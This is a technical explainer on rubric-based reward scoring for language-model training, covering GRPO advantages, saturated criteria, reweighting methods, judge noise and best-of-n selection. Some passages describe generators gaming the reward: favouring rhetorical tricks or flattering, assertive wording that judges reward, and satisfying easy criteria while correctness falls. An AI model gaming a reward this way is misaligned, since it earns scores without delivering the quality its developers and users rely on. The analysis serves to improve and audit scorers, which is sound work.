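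The comparison only works if the answers differ. Eight near copies will look like a real ceiling even when the scale is coarse, so it helps to include answers from another model. A simple way to look for false passes is to delete the sentence a criterion requires and check whether the scorer still passes the answer.

### How much one criterion can move the score

Let $w$ be a criterion's share of the total weight and $p$ the share of answers that pass it. The mark $c$ is either 0 or 1, so $c^2=c$ and the average of $c^2$ is also $p$. The variance of the mark is therefore $p-p^2$. Multiplying the mark by $w$ multiplies its variance by $w^2$, so the criterion contributes

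$$w^2\,p(1-p)$$

to the variance of the score. At $p=0.5$ this is $0.25\,w^2$. At $p=0.98$ it is $0.0196\,w^2$, about 13 times less. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted, independent criteria, and answers pass nine of them 98% of the time and the tenth half the time. The tenth then has 10% of the weight but supplies 59% of the variance.

This is an average over many groups. When answers pass a criterion 98% of the time, all eight candidates pass it in 85% of groups, and the criterion contributes nothing in those groups. In most of the other groups, a single answer fails, and the criterion can matter a lot.

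Criteria are rarely independent, so the full variance has a second part:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\sum_j w_j^2\,p_j(1-p_j)+2\sum_{j<k}w_jw_k\,(p_{jk}-p_jp_k)$$

Here $p_{jk}$ is the share of answers that pass both criteria, and the term in brackets is their covariance. If answers that pass one criterion are more likely to pass the other, the covariance is positive and increases the variance of the total. Ten identical criteria at $p=0.5$ contribute ten times the variance of ten independent ones with the same weights. The covariance can also be negative. If every complete answer is too long and every incomplete one is short enough, equally weighted marks for completeness and brevity give every answer the same total.

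A criterion that every answer passes has no covariance with anything, so it disappears from both parts.

### When only the voice differs

Suppose a scorer rates four answers on five equally weighted criteria, each out of 10. Every answer gets 10 for accuracy, clarity and safety, and 9 for coverage. Only their scores for engaging voice differ.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
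| Total of the four tied marks | 39 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| Engaging voice | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Mean of all five | 9.2 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| GRPO advantage | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | +1.41 |

The mean of the four scores is 9.4 and their standard deviation is 0.141. Answer D is 0.2 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.2/0.141, or 1.41. Voice has a fifth of the weight, but it determines the whole update. The update is also as large as it would be if the answers tied on voice and scored 7, 8, 8 and 9 for accuracy, because the advantages would be the same.

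Shrinking the gaps between marks doesn't change the advantages. With voice marks of 7.9, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1, the means are 9.38, 9.40, 9.40 and 9.42. The standard deviation shrinks to a tenth along with the gaps, so the advantages are again −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. If all four answers got 8 for voice, the scores would produce no update, but the smallest difference in marks that the scorer can give is enough to produce a full one.

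If the advantages weren't divided by the standard deviation, they would again be proportional to the gaps, at ±0.2 for the larger gaps and ±0.02 for the smaller ones. But the generator would still learn only voice from this group.

Whether this does harm depends on what earns the voice mark. If the livelier answer is more pleasant to read, the generator learns something useful. The danger is that the scorer consistently gives higher marks to, say, rhetorical questions or exclamation marks, which would push the generator toward them whenever candidates tie on the serious criteria.

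The tied criteria still offer some protection. If livelier answers start to contain mistakes, their accuracy marks should fall, and accuracy will again affect the ranking. This works only if the scorer detects the mistakes and the scale is fine enough to reflect them, because an answer can get worse without penalty as long as it still earns the top mark.

### Errors among the best texts

Zhang and colleagues argue that a scorer's errors among the highest-scoring texts matter most. In their model, the quality of the generator's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The scorer may put the answers in the wrong order, but its scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. Training raises the score subject to a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. At the optimum, it multiplies the probability of an answer with score $u$ by a factor proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$, and the average true quality is

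$$Q=\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of answers with score $u$. The exponential gives high scores most of the weight. With $\beta=0.1$, the top tenth of answers by score gets 63% of it. The KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, so different scorers can be compared at the same divergence.

The formula gives the following average quality for a perfect scorer, one that ranks the best tenth in reverse order, and one that ranks everything else in reverse order:

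| KL divergence | Perfect scorer | Best 10% reversed | Other 90% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 2.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 3.6 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

So the claim holds only under strong optimisation. At a divergence of 1.3, misranking the ordinary answers does far more harm than misranking the best tenth. By 2.9, a scorer that ranks only the best tenth correctly is nearly as good as a perfect one, while the scorer that reverses the best tenth has started to do worse. The harm is limited because every answer it misranks is still in the best tenth, and would be much greater if it gave top marks to poor answers.

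The theorem doesn't quite cover saturation, because it assumes that scores never tie. If the best tenth of answers all got the same top score, a strongly optimised generator would choose evenly among them and average quality would level off at 0.95, so ties alone would stop progress but not reverse it. The model also assumes that equally good answers get equal scores, which rules out a preference for style.

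The proposed remedy is to write criteria that separate strong answers. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric for each prompt, then used it to compare two strong answers and turned their differences into new or sharper criteria. In the longer version, the scorer regraded all the candidate answers with the new rubric, and the top two became the next pair to compare. For the blood-clot question, one added criterion required urgent imaging, and the two answers that had tied at 18 out of 20 scored 25 and 22 out of 27 on the new rubric.

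Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base against rubrics from different stages of this process, with GPT-4.1-mini as the scorer. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set from 16 leading models. For the win rates below, GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the post-trained version of the same base model.

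| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.335 |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 |

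In longer runs, the initial rubrics and those refined with a single pair led to an early peak and then a rapid decline. With rubrics refined with four great and diverse pairs, the decline came much later.

The evidence that the rubrics became more accurate at comparing strong answers is weaker than these results. On pairs of strong answers, the initial rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 in 40.3% of cases, and the rubric from four great pairs agreed in 49.2%. Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, so a rubric could improve its score just by breaking ties at random. The diverse version agreed in only 47.9% of cases but did better in training, though the 1.3-point gap in agreement is small enough that it may be chance.

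GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the results. This was a deliberate choice to keep disagreements between rubric writer and judge out of the experiment, but it means the win rates partly measure how well the generator learned GPT-4.1's preferences. HealthBench is a more independent check, and the score rose there too once the pairs were great. However, HealthBench mostly rewards content, as does a new criterion that asks for one more fact. The experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer the answers.

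### Are five criteria five measurements?

The example with the voice marks measured accuracy and voice separately, but a real judge may not score them independently. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) used four language models to compare answers on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. The judges marked correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style separately, then gave an overall verdict. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria.

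If five equally variable marks have pairwise correlations of 0.93, their average has 94% of the variance of a single mark, compared with 20% if the marks were independent. With correlations that high, the five criteria would provide little more information than one, so an answer that does well on all five would give a developer much less confirmation than it seems to.

During training, a style the scorer rewards could also raise the accuracy score. The covariance between the style and accuracy scores would then give style far more influence than its official weight, and the accuracy score would no longer reliably penalize inaccurate text.

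Some of the correlation between marks may reflect real differences in quality, because the answers came from models of different strength and a better model is often better at everything. Eight answers from one generator might show lower correlations, and Feuer and colleagues studied only this benchmark. They did test whether asking for all the marks at once caused the correlation. Marking each criterion separately changed the marks considerably but left the ranking of the models intact. A more direct test would be to insert a factual error into an answer and see which marks fall.

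The five marks left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts unexplained, and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Even when a judge gives almost the same mark for everything, its verdict can evidently depend on something else, or on chance.

Criteria within a rubric can also overlap. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, found that 16–28% of the rubrics from one training run had a pair of criteria where meeting one largely meant meeting the other. Yang and colleagues note that general criteria such as "well-organized" recur across prompts. A generator could meet them on every prompt by opening each answer with a neat bulleted summary.

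### Skipping groups and moving the weights

One response is to skip groups whose scores barely differ. This matters mainly when the scores are close but not equal, since groups that tie exactly give no update anyway.

Chen and colleagues flag a group when its scores have a low standard deviation or too many ties, and they leave flagged groups out of training. They then compare the answers in each group by their three-word sequences and by a numerical representation of their meaning. If the answers are similar on both measures, they discard the group. If the answers differ, the rubric has probably failed, so they save the group for work on the rubric.

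In tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, the full method averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 70.8 when updating on every group. A simpler filter for collapsed groups, without the rest of the sorting, averaged 70.9. The benchmarks cover mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, so they provide little evidence about whether the method improves prose. A threshold can also discard small differences that are real.

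Tyagi and colleagues' method, POW3R, keeps every group but gives more weight to criteria that separate the answers. After each pass through the data, it divides the standard deviation of each criterion's marks by the average for that category of criteria. It averages this ratio with 1, limits the result to between 0.67 and 1.5, and moves the criterion's multiplier a fifth of the way towards that value. It then rescales the weights so that each category keeps its share of the total.

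In a category with two equally weighted criteria, where half the answers pass one and every answer passes the other, the target multipliers are 1.48 and 0.67. The informative criterion's share of the weight rises from 50% to 54% after one round of reweighting and approaches 69% if the pass rates stay the same. The criterion that every answer passes keeps some weight, so it can still lower the score of later answers that fail it.

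On the harder HealthBench prompts, POW3R raised Qwen3-4B's score from 28.0 to 32.7, compared with 29.6 for fixed weights and 30.5 for fixed weights with balanced categories. In a test with images, POW3R reached the same scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. However, the models that graded the outputs in training and evaluation were closely related, so they may share blind spots. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, reweighting the rubric did worse than leaving it unchanged.

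Other methods also give more weight to criteria that divide the answers. *RuACT* (2026) tests a simplified version that multiplies each weight by $1+2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that pass, so no weight grows by more than half. DIVA, described in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), goes further and replaces the human weights with the variance, $p(1-p)$. A trivial criterion that half the answers pass then counts about 13 times as much as a vital one that 98% pass.

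None of these formulas changes the advantages in the example with the voice marks. Only voice varies there, so any positive weight on it gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Reweighting changes GRPO's advantages only when at least two criteria vary.

### Normalising each criterion separately

Unlike GRPO, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each criterion's marks within the group before adding them, then normalises the totals across the whole batch of prompts. Suppose there are two answers and two criteria, and one answer fails both. GRPO gives the other answer the same advantage whether it passes one criterion or both, while GDPO gives it twice as much for passing both.

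GDPO can lose the differences between answers when opposing marks add up to a tie, although Liu and colleagues claim that it preserves them. In their example, three answers get 1, 1 and 0 on one criterion and 0, 0 and 1 on another. After GDPO normalises the marks for each criterion, the two sets are exact opposites, so with equal weights they still add up to zero for every answer.

The experiments support GDPO for rewards that a program can check. In five runs on a task where a small model had to call software tools, average accuracy rose from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8% with GDPO, and correct formatting rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. When Liu and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, the model never learned the format, so that change may not be a simple cure for inflated gaps.

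Normalising each criterion separately could make the problem worse when a language model gives the marks. Suppose four answers get 4, 10, 10 and 10 for accuracy and 8.1, 8.0, 8.0 and 7.9 for voice. Before the batch step, GDPO gives the inaccurate answer an advantage of −0.32 and the accurate answer with the lowest voice mark −0.84, so a gap of 0.2 in voice outweighs a gap of 6 in accuracy. GRPO on the summed marks would give that same accurate answer a clearly positive advantage.

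### Writing new criteria during training

If the answers differ in ways the rubric misses, the obvious solution is to add criteria. According to Tyagi and colleagues, *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) finds new criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers. The rubric can then change as the generator changes, whereas Zhang and colleagues refined theirs before training began.

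Chen and colleagues train the generator to write better rubrics. When too many groups have uniformly high scores, training switches to rubric writing. The generator proposes several rubrics for a saved prompt, and a fixed judge uses each one to score the same two answers. A rubric gets a higher reward if it widens the gap between their scores. Over training, the share of criteria with concrete expected values rose from 10.1% to 18.0%, and the share that were little more than labels fell from 20.9% to 9.9%. About a quarter of groups still tied exactly, mostly at high scores.

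It is easy to reward a new rubric automatically for spreading answers apart, but this doesn't ensure that it puts them in the right order. The new rubric earns credit for separating the answers in the order the old rubric put them. If the old scores tied exactly, a fixed rule arbitrarily picks one answer as better, and the new rubric earns credit for agreeing with that choice.

### Why reweighting can favour the easiest trick

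Variance in a criterion's scores shows that the scorer treats answers differently, but not why. If a criterion is so vague that the scorer passes half the answers at random, the variance is as high as it can be, and POW3R would raise the criterion's weight. Scoring the same answers twice would reveal the problem, because some of the verdicts would change.

A trick that earns a pass from the scorer is more dangerous, because repeated scoring gives the same result. The criterion's variance is 0.09 when one answer in ten uses the trick and 0.25 when half do. Reweighting therefore gives the criterion the most weight while the trick is spreading, and withdraws that weight only once nearly every answer uses the trick. A hard criterion that no answer passes gets no extra weight. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that any consistent bias in the judge's marks affects where the weight goes.

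Ordinary weighted sums already favour criteria that are easy to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of a medical rubric that awards the same points for a correct decision about urgency as for a reminder to drink water. The generator may lack the clinical reasoning needed for the decision, but it can add the reminder with almost no effort.

Liu and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems within a length limit, with one reward for correctness and another for brevity. The smallest model earned nearly the full reward for brevity, the easier goal, in about 100 steps, while its correctness fell at first. In a larger model, cutting the weight on brevity to three quarters or half had little effect on how often answers were too long. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on a set of competition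 problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

That solution needs a reliable mark for correctness. For open-ended writing, a developer could reward voice only when an answer passes on accuracy, but an inaccurate answer that wrongly passed would still earn the voice reward. *MetaRubric* (2026) reweights more cautiously. It shifts weight towards groups of criteria that the generator fails, as measured in a separate grading pass that is independent of the training reward. If that pass uses a stricter scorer, a criterion with many false passes can gain weight even though it looks saturated in training. But the training scorer still awards the marks, so the extra weight also increases the reward for its false passes.

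## How far can a narrow lead in score be trusted?

When candidate texts tie on most criteria, a small lead in score decides the winner. The lead may come from a real difference in quality, from random noise or from a bias in the scorer. Grading the texts several times reduces the noise but not the bias.

Suppose two texts differ in true quality by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.2. If a program grades each text $k$ times and compares the averages, the better text wins with probability

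$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\Delta-b)\sqrt{k}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in quality, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in one grading, and $b$ is a bonus the scorer gives the worse text for its style. $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

| Gradings per text | Better text wins if there is no bonus | Worse text wins if it gets a bonus of 0.15 |
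|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 57% |
| 9 | 86% | 70% |
| 100 | over 99% | 96% |

Without a bonus, averaging nine gradings turns a weak preference for the better text into a fairly reliable one. With the bonus, the worse text leads by 0.05 on average. The better text still wins 43% of single gradings because of noise, but averaging removes most of that noise and so makes the worse text's lead more reliable too.

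A bonus can change which text wins only if it exceeds the difference in quality between the texts. A bonus of 0.15 would hardly matter between a good text and a terrible one, but it can decide the winner among candidates of similar quality, where leads tend to be narrow.

### How noisy are real judges?

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini grade the same pairs of good answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points on a ten-point scale. The two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other.

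By the formula above, if the judge graded each answer once, it would rank a pair with a gap of 0.36 in its usual order 66% of the time, and a pair with a gap of 0.19 only 59% of the time. Reaching 95% would take about 15 gradings per answer for the wider gap and 54 for the narrower one. These figures are rough, because most of the scores were bunched above 9 out of 10 and can't have followed a normal distribution.

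The judges were steadier when they saw both answers and chose the better one. On average, 13.6% of their verdicts went against their own majority verdict for that pair. This rate varied widely between pairs. Many got almost the same verdict every time, but eight of the 29 had rates above 20% with each judge. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 in 86.6% of cases, and a vote among 11 verdicts matched it in 95%. For the less stable half of the tasks, even 50 votes were not enough to reach 95%.

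All of these figures measure how consistent a judge is, so a judge that always preferred the worse answer would get a perfect result. GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer labelled A on 21 of the 29 tasks, which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for whichever answer comes first. But GPT-4o-mini had also written the A answers, so it may have preferred its own style, and more votes would not correct either bias.

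Setting the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero cut the flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. This makes a verdict easier to reproduce, but mostly by making the judge repeat one draw, not by averaging out the noise. In a separate test, rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, so even a perfectly repeatable verdict can depend on how the instructions happen to be worded. The study is small and both judges came from OpenAI, so other judges may be more or less noisy.

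### Why the winner's score is too high

The text with the highest score also tends to be one whose score was raised by noise. The largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.03 for n = 4 and 1.77 for n = 16. If all the candidates are equally good and the noise in their scores is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, the winner's score overstates its quality on average by 0.21 with four candidates and 0.35 with 16.

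If the candidates differ in quality, some of the winner's lead over the average is real. Let $\sigma_q$ be the standard deviation of quality, $\sigma_z$ that of the noise, and $e_n$ the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. If both quality and noise follow normal distributions, the winner exceeds the average candidate by

$$e_n\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_z^2}\ \text{ in score}\qquad\text{and}\qquad e_n\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_z^2}}\ \text{ in quality.}$$

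With $\sigma_q=0.1$ and $\sigma_z=0.2$, the winner of four candidates scores 0.23 above the average, but its quality is only 0.05 above average. The winner of 16 scores 0.39 above the average, and its quality is 0.08 above average. A developer who moved from four candidates to 16 would see the average winning score rise by 0.16, but quality would rise by only 0.03.

Luck also inflates the winner's lead over the runner-up. Even when four texts are equally good, this amount of noise puts the top score an average of 0.15 above the next.

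Grading the winner again and reporting only the new score removes the overstatement caused by noise, but the new score will still contain any bias.

### Agreement about prompts and agreement about answers

Developers often check a scorer by pooling answers to many prompts and correlating its scores with reference scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) finds that this correlation can look acceptable even when the scorer is bad at choosing among answers to the same prompt.

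The main test used four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Two answers came from Llama-3.3-70B with the same instructions, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The reference scores came with the data.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global correlation | Agreement with the reference scores across all answers to all prompts | 0.47 |
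| Within-prompt correlation | The same, after subtracting each prompt's average from its scores | 0.27 |
| Tied pairs | Pairs of answers to one prompt with the same score from GPT-5 | 67% |
| Top-1 accuracy | How often GPT-5's choice was the answer with the best reference score | 31.6% |
| Recovery | How much of the possible gain over random choice GPT-5's choices achieved | 21.0% |

Choosing at random would give a top-1 accuracy of about 25%, so GPT-5 added less than seven points. Recovery also takes into account how much each wrong choice costs:

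$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\bar O_{\text{chosen}}-\bar O_{\text{random}}}{\bar O_{\text{best}}-\bar O_{\text{random}}}$$

The three $\bar O$ terms are the average reference scores of the answers the scorer selected, of randomly selected answers, and of the best answer to each prompt. Recovery is 100% if the scorer always selects the best answer, 0% if it does as well as chance, and negative if it does worse than chance.

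Landesberg gives an example with four answers whose reference scores are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice averages 0.74. If the scorer ranks the last answer lowest and ties the other three, the average rises to 0.76, which recovers 13% of the possible gain over a random choice. Avoiding the worst answer helps little here because most of the possible gain comes from finding the best one.

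The global correlation was much higher than the within-prompt one because all the models answered some prompts well and others poorly, and GPT-5 and the reference often agreed about which prompts those were. That agreement doesn't help a program choose among answers to one prompt, for the same reason that a criterion every candidate passes doesn't help.

The global correlation can be split into a part from differences between prompts and a part from differences within them:

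$$r=r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B_S B_O}+r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B_S)(1-B_O)}$$

In the study, $B_S$, the share of the variance in the scorer's marks that lies between prompts, was 74%, and $B_O$, the same share for the reference scores, was 81%. The within-prompt part of the global correlation is therefore 0.27 × 0.22, or about 0.06, and the other 0.41 comes from differences between prompts. With the same shares, a scorer whose marks were unrelated to quality within each prompt would still have a global correlation of 0.41, and one whose marks tracked quality perfectly within each prompt would reach only 0.63. Many developers would consider both correlations acceptable.

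### Ties at the top

GPT-5 could give any whole-number score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. It gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, compared with 16% for the reference scores. In 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared GPT-5's top score, so the program had to pick one of them at random. Some of these ties are unsurprising, since two of the four answers came from the same model with the same instructions. When GPT-5 scored two answers differently, it agreed with the reference about which was better 67.6% of the time.

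A finer scale would probably help little. In Landesberg's simulations, which kept the noise fixed, recovery was 57.6% with a continuous scale, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. GPT-5 already had 101 levels and left most of them unused, so the problem seems to be that it tends to give similar answers the same score.

Recalibrating the scores doesn't help either. A calibration that preserves their order can bring them closer to the reference scores on average, but it can't separate tied answers. When Landesberg tried this on five judges, the global correlation rose by an average of 23%, but recovery fell by 0.3 points. Letting the calibration also use answer length raised recovery by 2.6 points, mainly by breaking ties, but the judges' preferences then agreed with the reference less often.

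### Better judges and easier tests

Landesberg also compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 18.6% |

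Every judge's global correlation was higher than its within-prompt correlation, but global correlation still ranked the five judges in the same order as recovery did. It therefore has some use for comparing judges on the same data. However, it is a poor guide to how well any one judge will choose, and it can't be compared across test sets.

The dataset also contained a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. When Landesberg included these answers, GPT-5's global correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. Both rose because GPT-5 rejected answers that anyone would reject, not because it had become better at telling the four serious answers apart. Recovery is therefore only informative if the test candidates are as similar as those the program will choose from in practice.

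When quality and noise are normally distributed and no scores tie, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. In the earlier example with $\sigma_q=0.1$ and $\sigma_z=0.2$, that correlation is 0.45, so choosing the highest-scoring of four outputs achieves 45% of the possible gain. Averaging nine gradings would raise both figures to 83%, provided the scorer has no bias.

Landesberg gives different approximate thresholds for best-of-four, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.17 for 25% recovery, 0.42 for 50% and 0.76 for 75%. The lowest looks too optimistic, because a correlation of 0.27 gave only 21% recovery in the main test. The simple rule fits the five judges better, as each one's recovery is within six points of its within-prompt correlation. Landesberg's advice that best-of-four starts to be worthwhile at a correlation of about 0.4 is reasonable under either the thresholds or the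 simple rule.

Neither version explains the result of a small pilot whose setup was the closest to ordinary best-of-n. Llama-3.3-70B wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts with the same instructions, GPT-4.1-mini scored them and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The global correlation was 0.70 and the within-prompt correlation 0.29, but recovery was only 2.2%, and 69% of pairs tied. With only 24 prompts, the low recovery could easily be bad luck. It could also be that the judge's scores separated weak answers from good ones, which raises the correlation, but didn't identify the best of the good ones. Candidates from one generator also tend to be more alike, which leaves less to gain from choosing between them.

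The reference scores are themselves proxies for quality, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference. GPT-5.2's global correlation of 0.87 is surprisingly far above the 0.47 of GPT-5, a closely related model, and the gap may reflect the reference scores as much as the judges. A test on mathematics problems avoids this uncertainty because the answers are either right or wrong. Selection was still weak there, with a global correlation of 0.38, a within-prompt correlation of 0.30 and recovery of 30%, so errors in the reference scores are not the only cause.

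Landesberg studied a single selection with a fixed judge and did no training. If the judge's errors are mostly random, a recovery of 21% might only slow training down.

### Comparing texts directly

If a judge gives two answers the same score, it may still be able to pick the better one when it compares them side by side. Landesberg tested this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of answers, choosing between the answers in each pair either by their separate scores or by GPT-5's direct comparison.

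| Method | Ties | Agreement with the reference when not tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

When GPT-5 scored answers separately, it gave tied scores in 3,662 pairs where the reference preferred one answer. When it compared the two answers directly, it nearly always chose one, and its choice was right 78.5% of the time. It was right more often when the reference scores were far apart (94.1%) than when they were close (66.3%). Direct comparison therefore detected many differences that separate scoring missed. These percentages are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, but both methods were tested on the same pairs.

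The gain disappeared in a stricter test with four candidates per prompt. The judge either scored each candidate separately, which takes four calls, or compared every pair, which takes six longer calls. A third version used only four of the six comparisons, so its compute was closer to that of separate scoring.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, all six comparisons | Recovery, four comparisons |
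|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Comparing all the pairs used more than twice as many tokens as separate scoring and gave worse results with both judges. These samples are too small to settle the matter. Four comparisons did better than six, which is hard to explain except by chance, and GPT-5's recovery from separate scores was almost four times as high as in the main test. In a larger test with four candidates, recovery was 51.3% with direct comparison and 20.7% with separate scores, but only about one prompt in 5,000 had all six comparisons.

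Comparing every pair of $n$ candidates takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, so the number grows quickly, from 6 for four candidates to 120 for 16. It doubles if the judge compares each pair in both orders, a common way to reduce position bias. Sorting the candidates would take fewer comparisons but requires consistent preferences, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

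Direct comparison also makes the judge more sensitive to style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the answer a judge had rejected in a direct comparison and had another model make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to keep the facts the same. The rewritten answer beat the original winner in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the judge scored the two answers separately. The four judges were open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

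In another experiment, Tripathi and colleagues told judges to consider only whether answers followed three checkable formatting instructions. When two answers followed them equally well, the judges gave tied scores in 85–93% of cases if they scored each answer separately, but called a tie in only 2–7% if they compared the two directly. The direct comparisons tended to favour assertive, wordy or flattering answers. When an answer that broke one or two of the instructions was made to sound assertive, judges became much more likely to prefer it to a correct answer in a direct comparison, but their separate scores hardly changed.

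These results are compatible with Landesberg's. Separate scores are often too coarse to register small differences in quality or style, while direct comparison reveals both. In Landesberg's pairs, the differences it revealed were mostly real improvements according to the reference, whereas Tripathi and colleagues deliberately created pairs that differed mainly in tone. Direct comparison is therefore most useful when candidates differ more in substance than in style, which a developer would have to check on real candidates.

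According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, separate scoring is more easily fooled by answers written to deceive the judge.

### One good text among several flawed ones

A scorer that compares pairs fairly well can still often fail to pick the best text from a larger group. In the example at the start of this section, the better text beats one worse text 64% of the time on a single grading. Against five texts that are each worse by the same 0.1, it comes first only 29% of the time, because noise can lift any one of the five above it.

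Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, found a similar decline in the evaluation of research agents, programs that search for information and write reports. They copied records of agents' work and final reports, and planted one flaw in each copy, such as an invented finding or a citation attached to the wrong claim. Graduate-level annotators checked that the flaw was present in the copy and absent from the original. A judge passed the test if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

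Even with a single flawed copy, the best of 14 judges scored the original higher in only 45.7% of cases for flaws in reasoning, 54.5% for flaws in tool use and 47.5% for flaws in the final report. Picking at random would succeed 50% of the time. But a tie counted as a failure, so results below 50% don't necessarily mean the judges were worse than chance at detecting the flaws. Many copies differed from the original by a sentence or less, and a judge that missed the change had no basis for scoring them differently.

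Accuracy fell further when the judge had to score the original above all of four to seven flawed copies. It fell most for records of the agents' work, which are long and spread the relevant evidence over many steps, and less for final reports. The choice was also harder than usual because every copy was almost identical to the original. But best-of-n candidates often share most of their content too, and a single false claim may be the main difference between them.

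*Time to REFLECT* found that GPT-5.4 detected 37.1% of reasoning flaws when it graded whole records and 55.7% when it graded individual steps. A small flaw affects the score of a long text less than the score of the passage that contains it. But some flaws, such as drifting off topic, were easier to detect in the whole text.

### When is a stronger check worth paying for?

If narrow leads are unreliable, a developer might use the cheap scorer for clear cases and pay for a stronger check when the lead is small. Landesberg simulated this by using the reference scores as the stronger check on a quarter of the prompts. Checking the prompts with the smallest leads gave an average reference score of 0.796, compared with 0.795 for checking randomly selected prompts. An ideal selection would have reached 0.834.

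The simplest explanation is that 99% of prompts had a tie for the top score, so the lead was almost always zero and could not show which prompts needed a check.

Landesberg also suggests a more general reason. The value of a check depends on how often the scorer is wrong and on how much a wrong choice costs:

$$\text{expected gain}=P(\text{wrong})\times(\text{average loss when wrong})$$

GPT-5 was slightly more likely to be right when the lead was wider, but its mistakes also tended to be slightly worse, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The same can happen in any loop that uses a scorer. If four near-identical answers tie, the scorer's choice is almost random, but a wrong choice does little harm. A bad answer that earns a large style bonus has a wide lead, and choosing it is a serious mistake. This argument is sound, but the dataset provides little evidence for it because so few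 prompts had any lead.

On a sample of 500 prompts, two other signals were better than the lead for deciding which prompts to check. They were the width of the 95% confidence interval GPT-5 gave for each score, and how much its scores varied over five gradings of the same answer. Both had a correlation of 0.26 with the gain from a check, compared with 0.01 for the lead. Checking the quarter of prompts with the widest intervals achieved 26% of the possible improvement over random checking, while using the lead achieved 5%. The intervals were useful even though they were too narrow, containing the reference score only 74% of the time.

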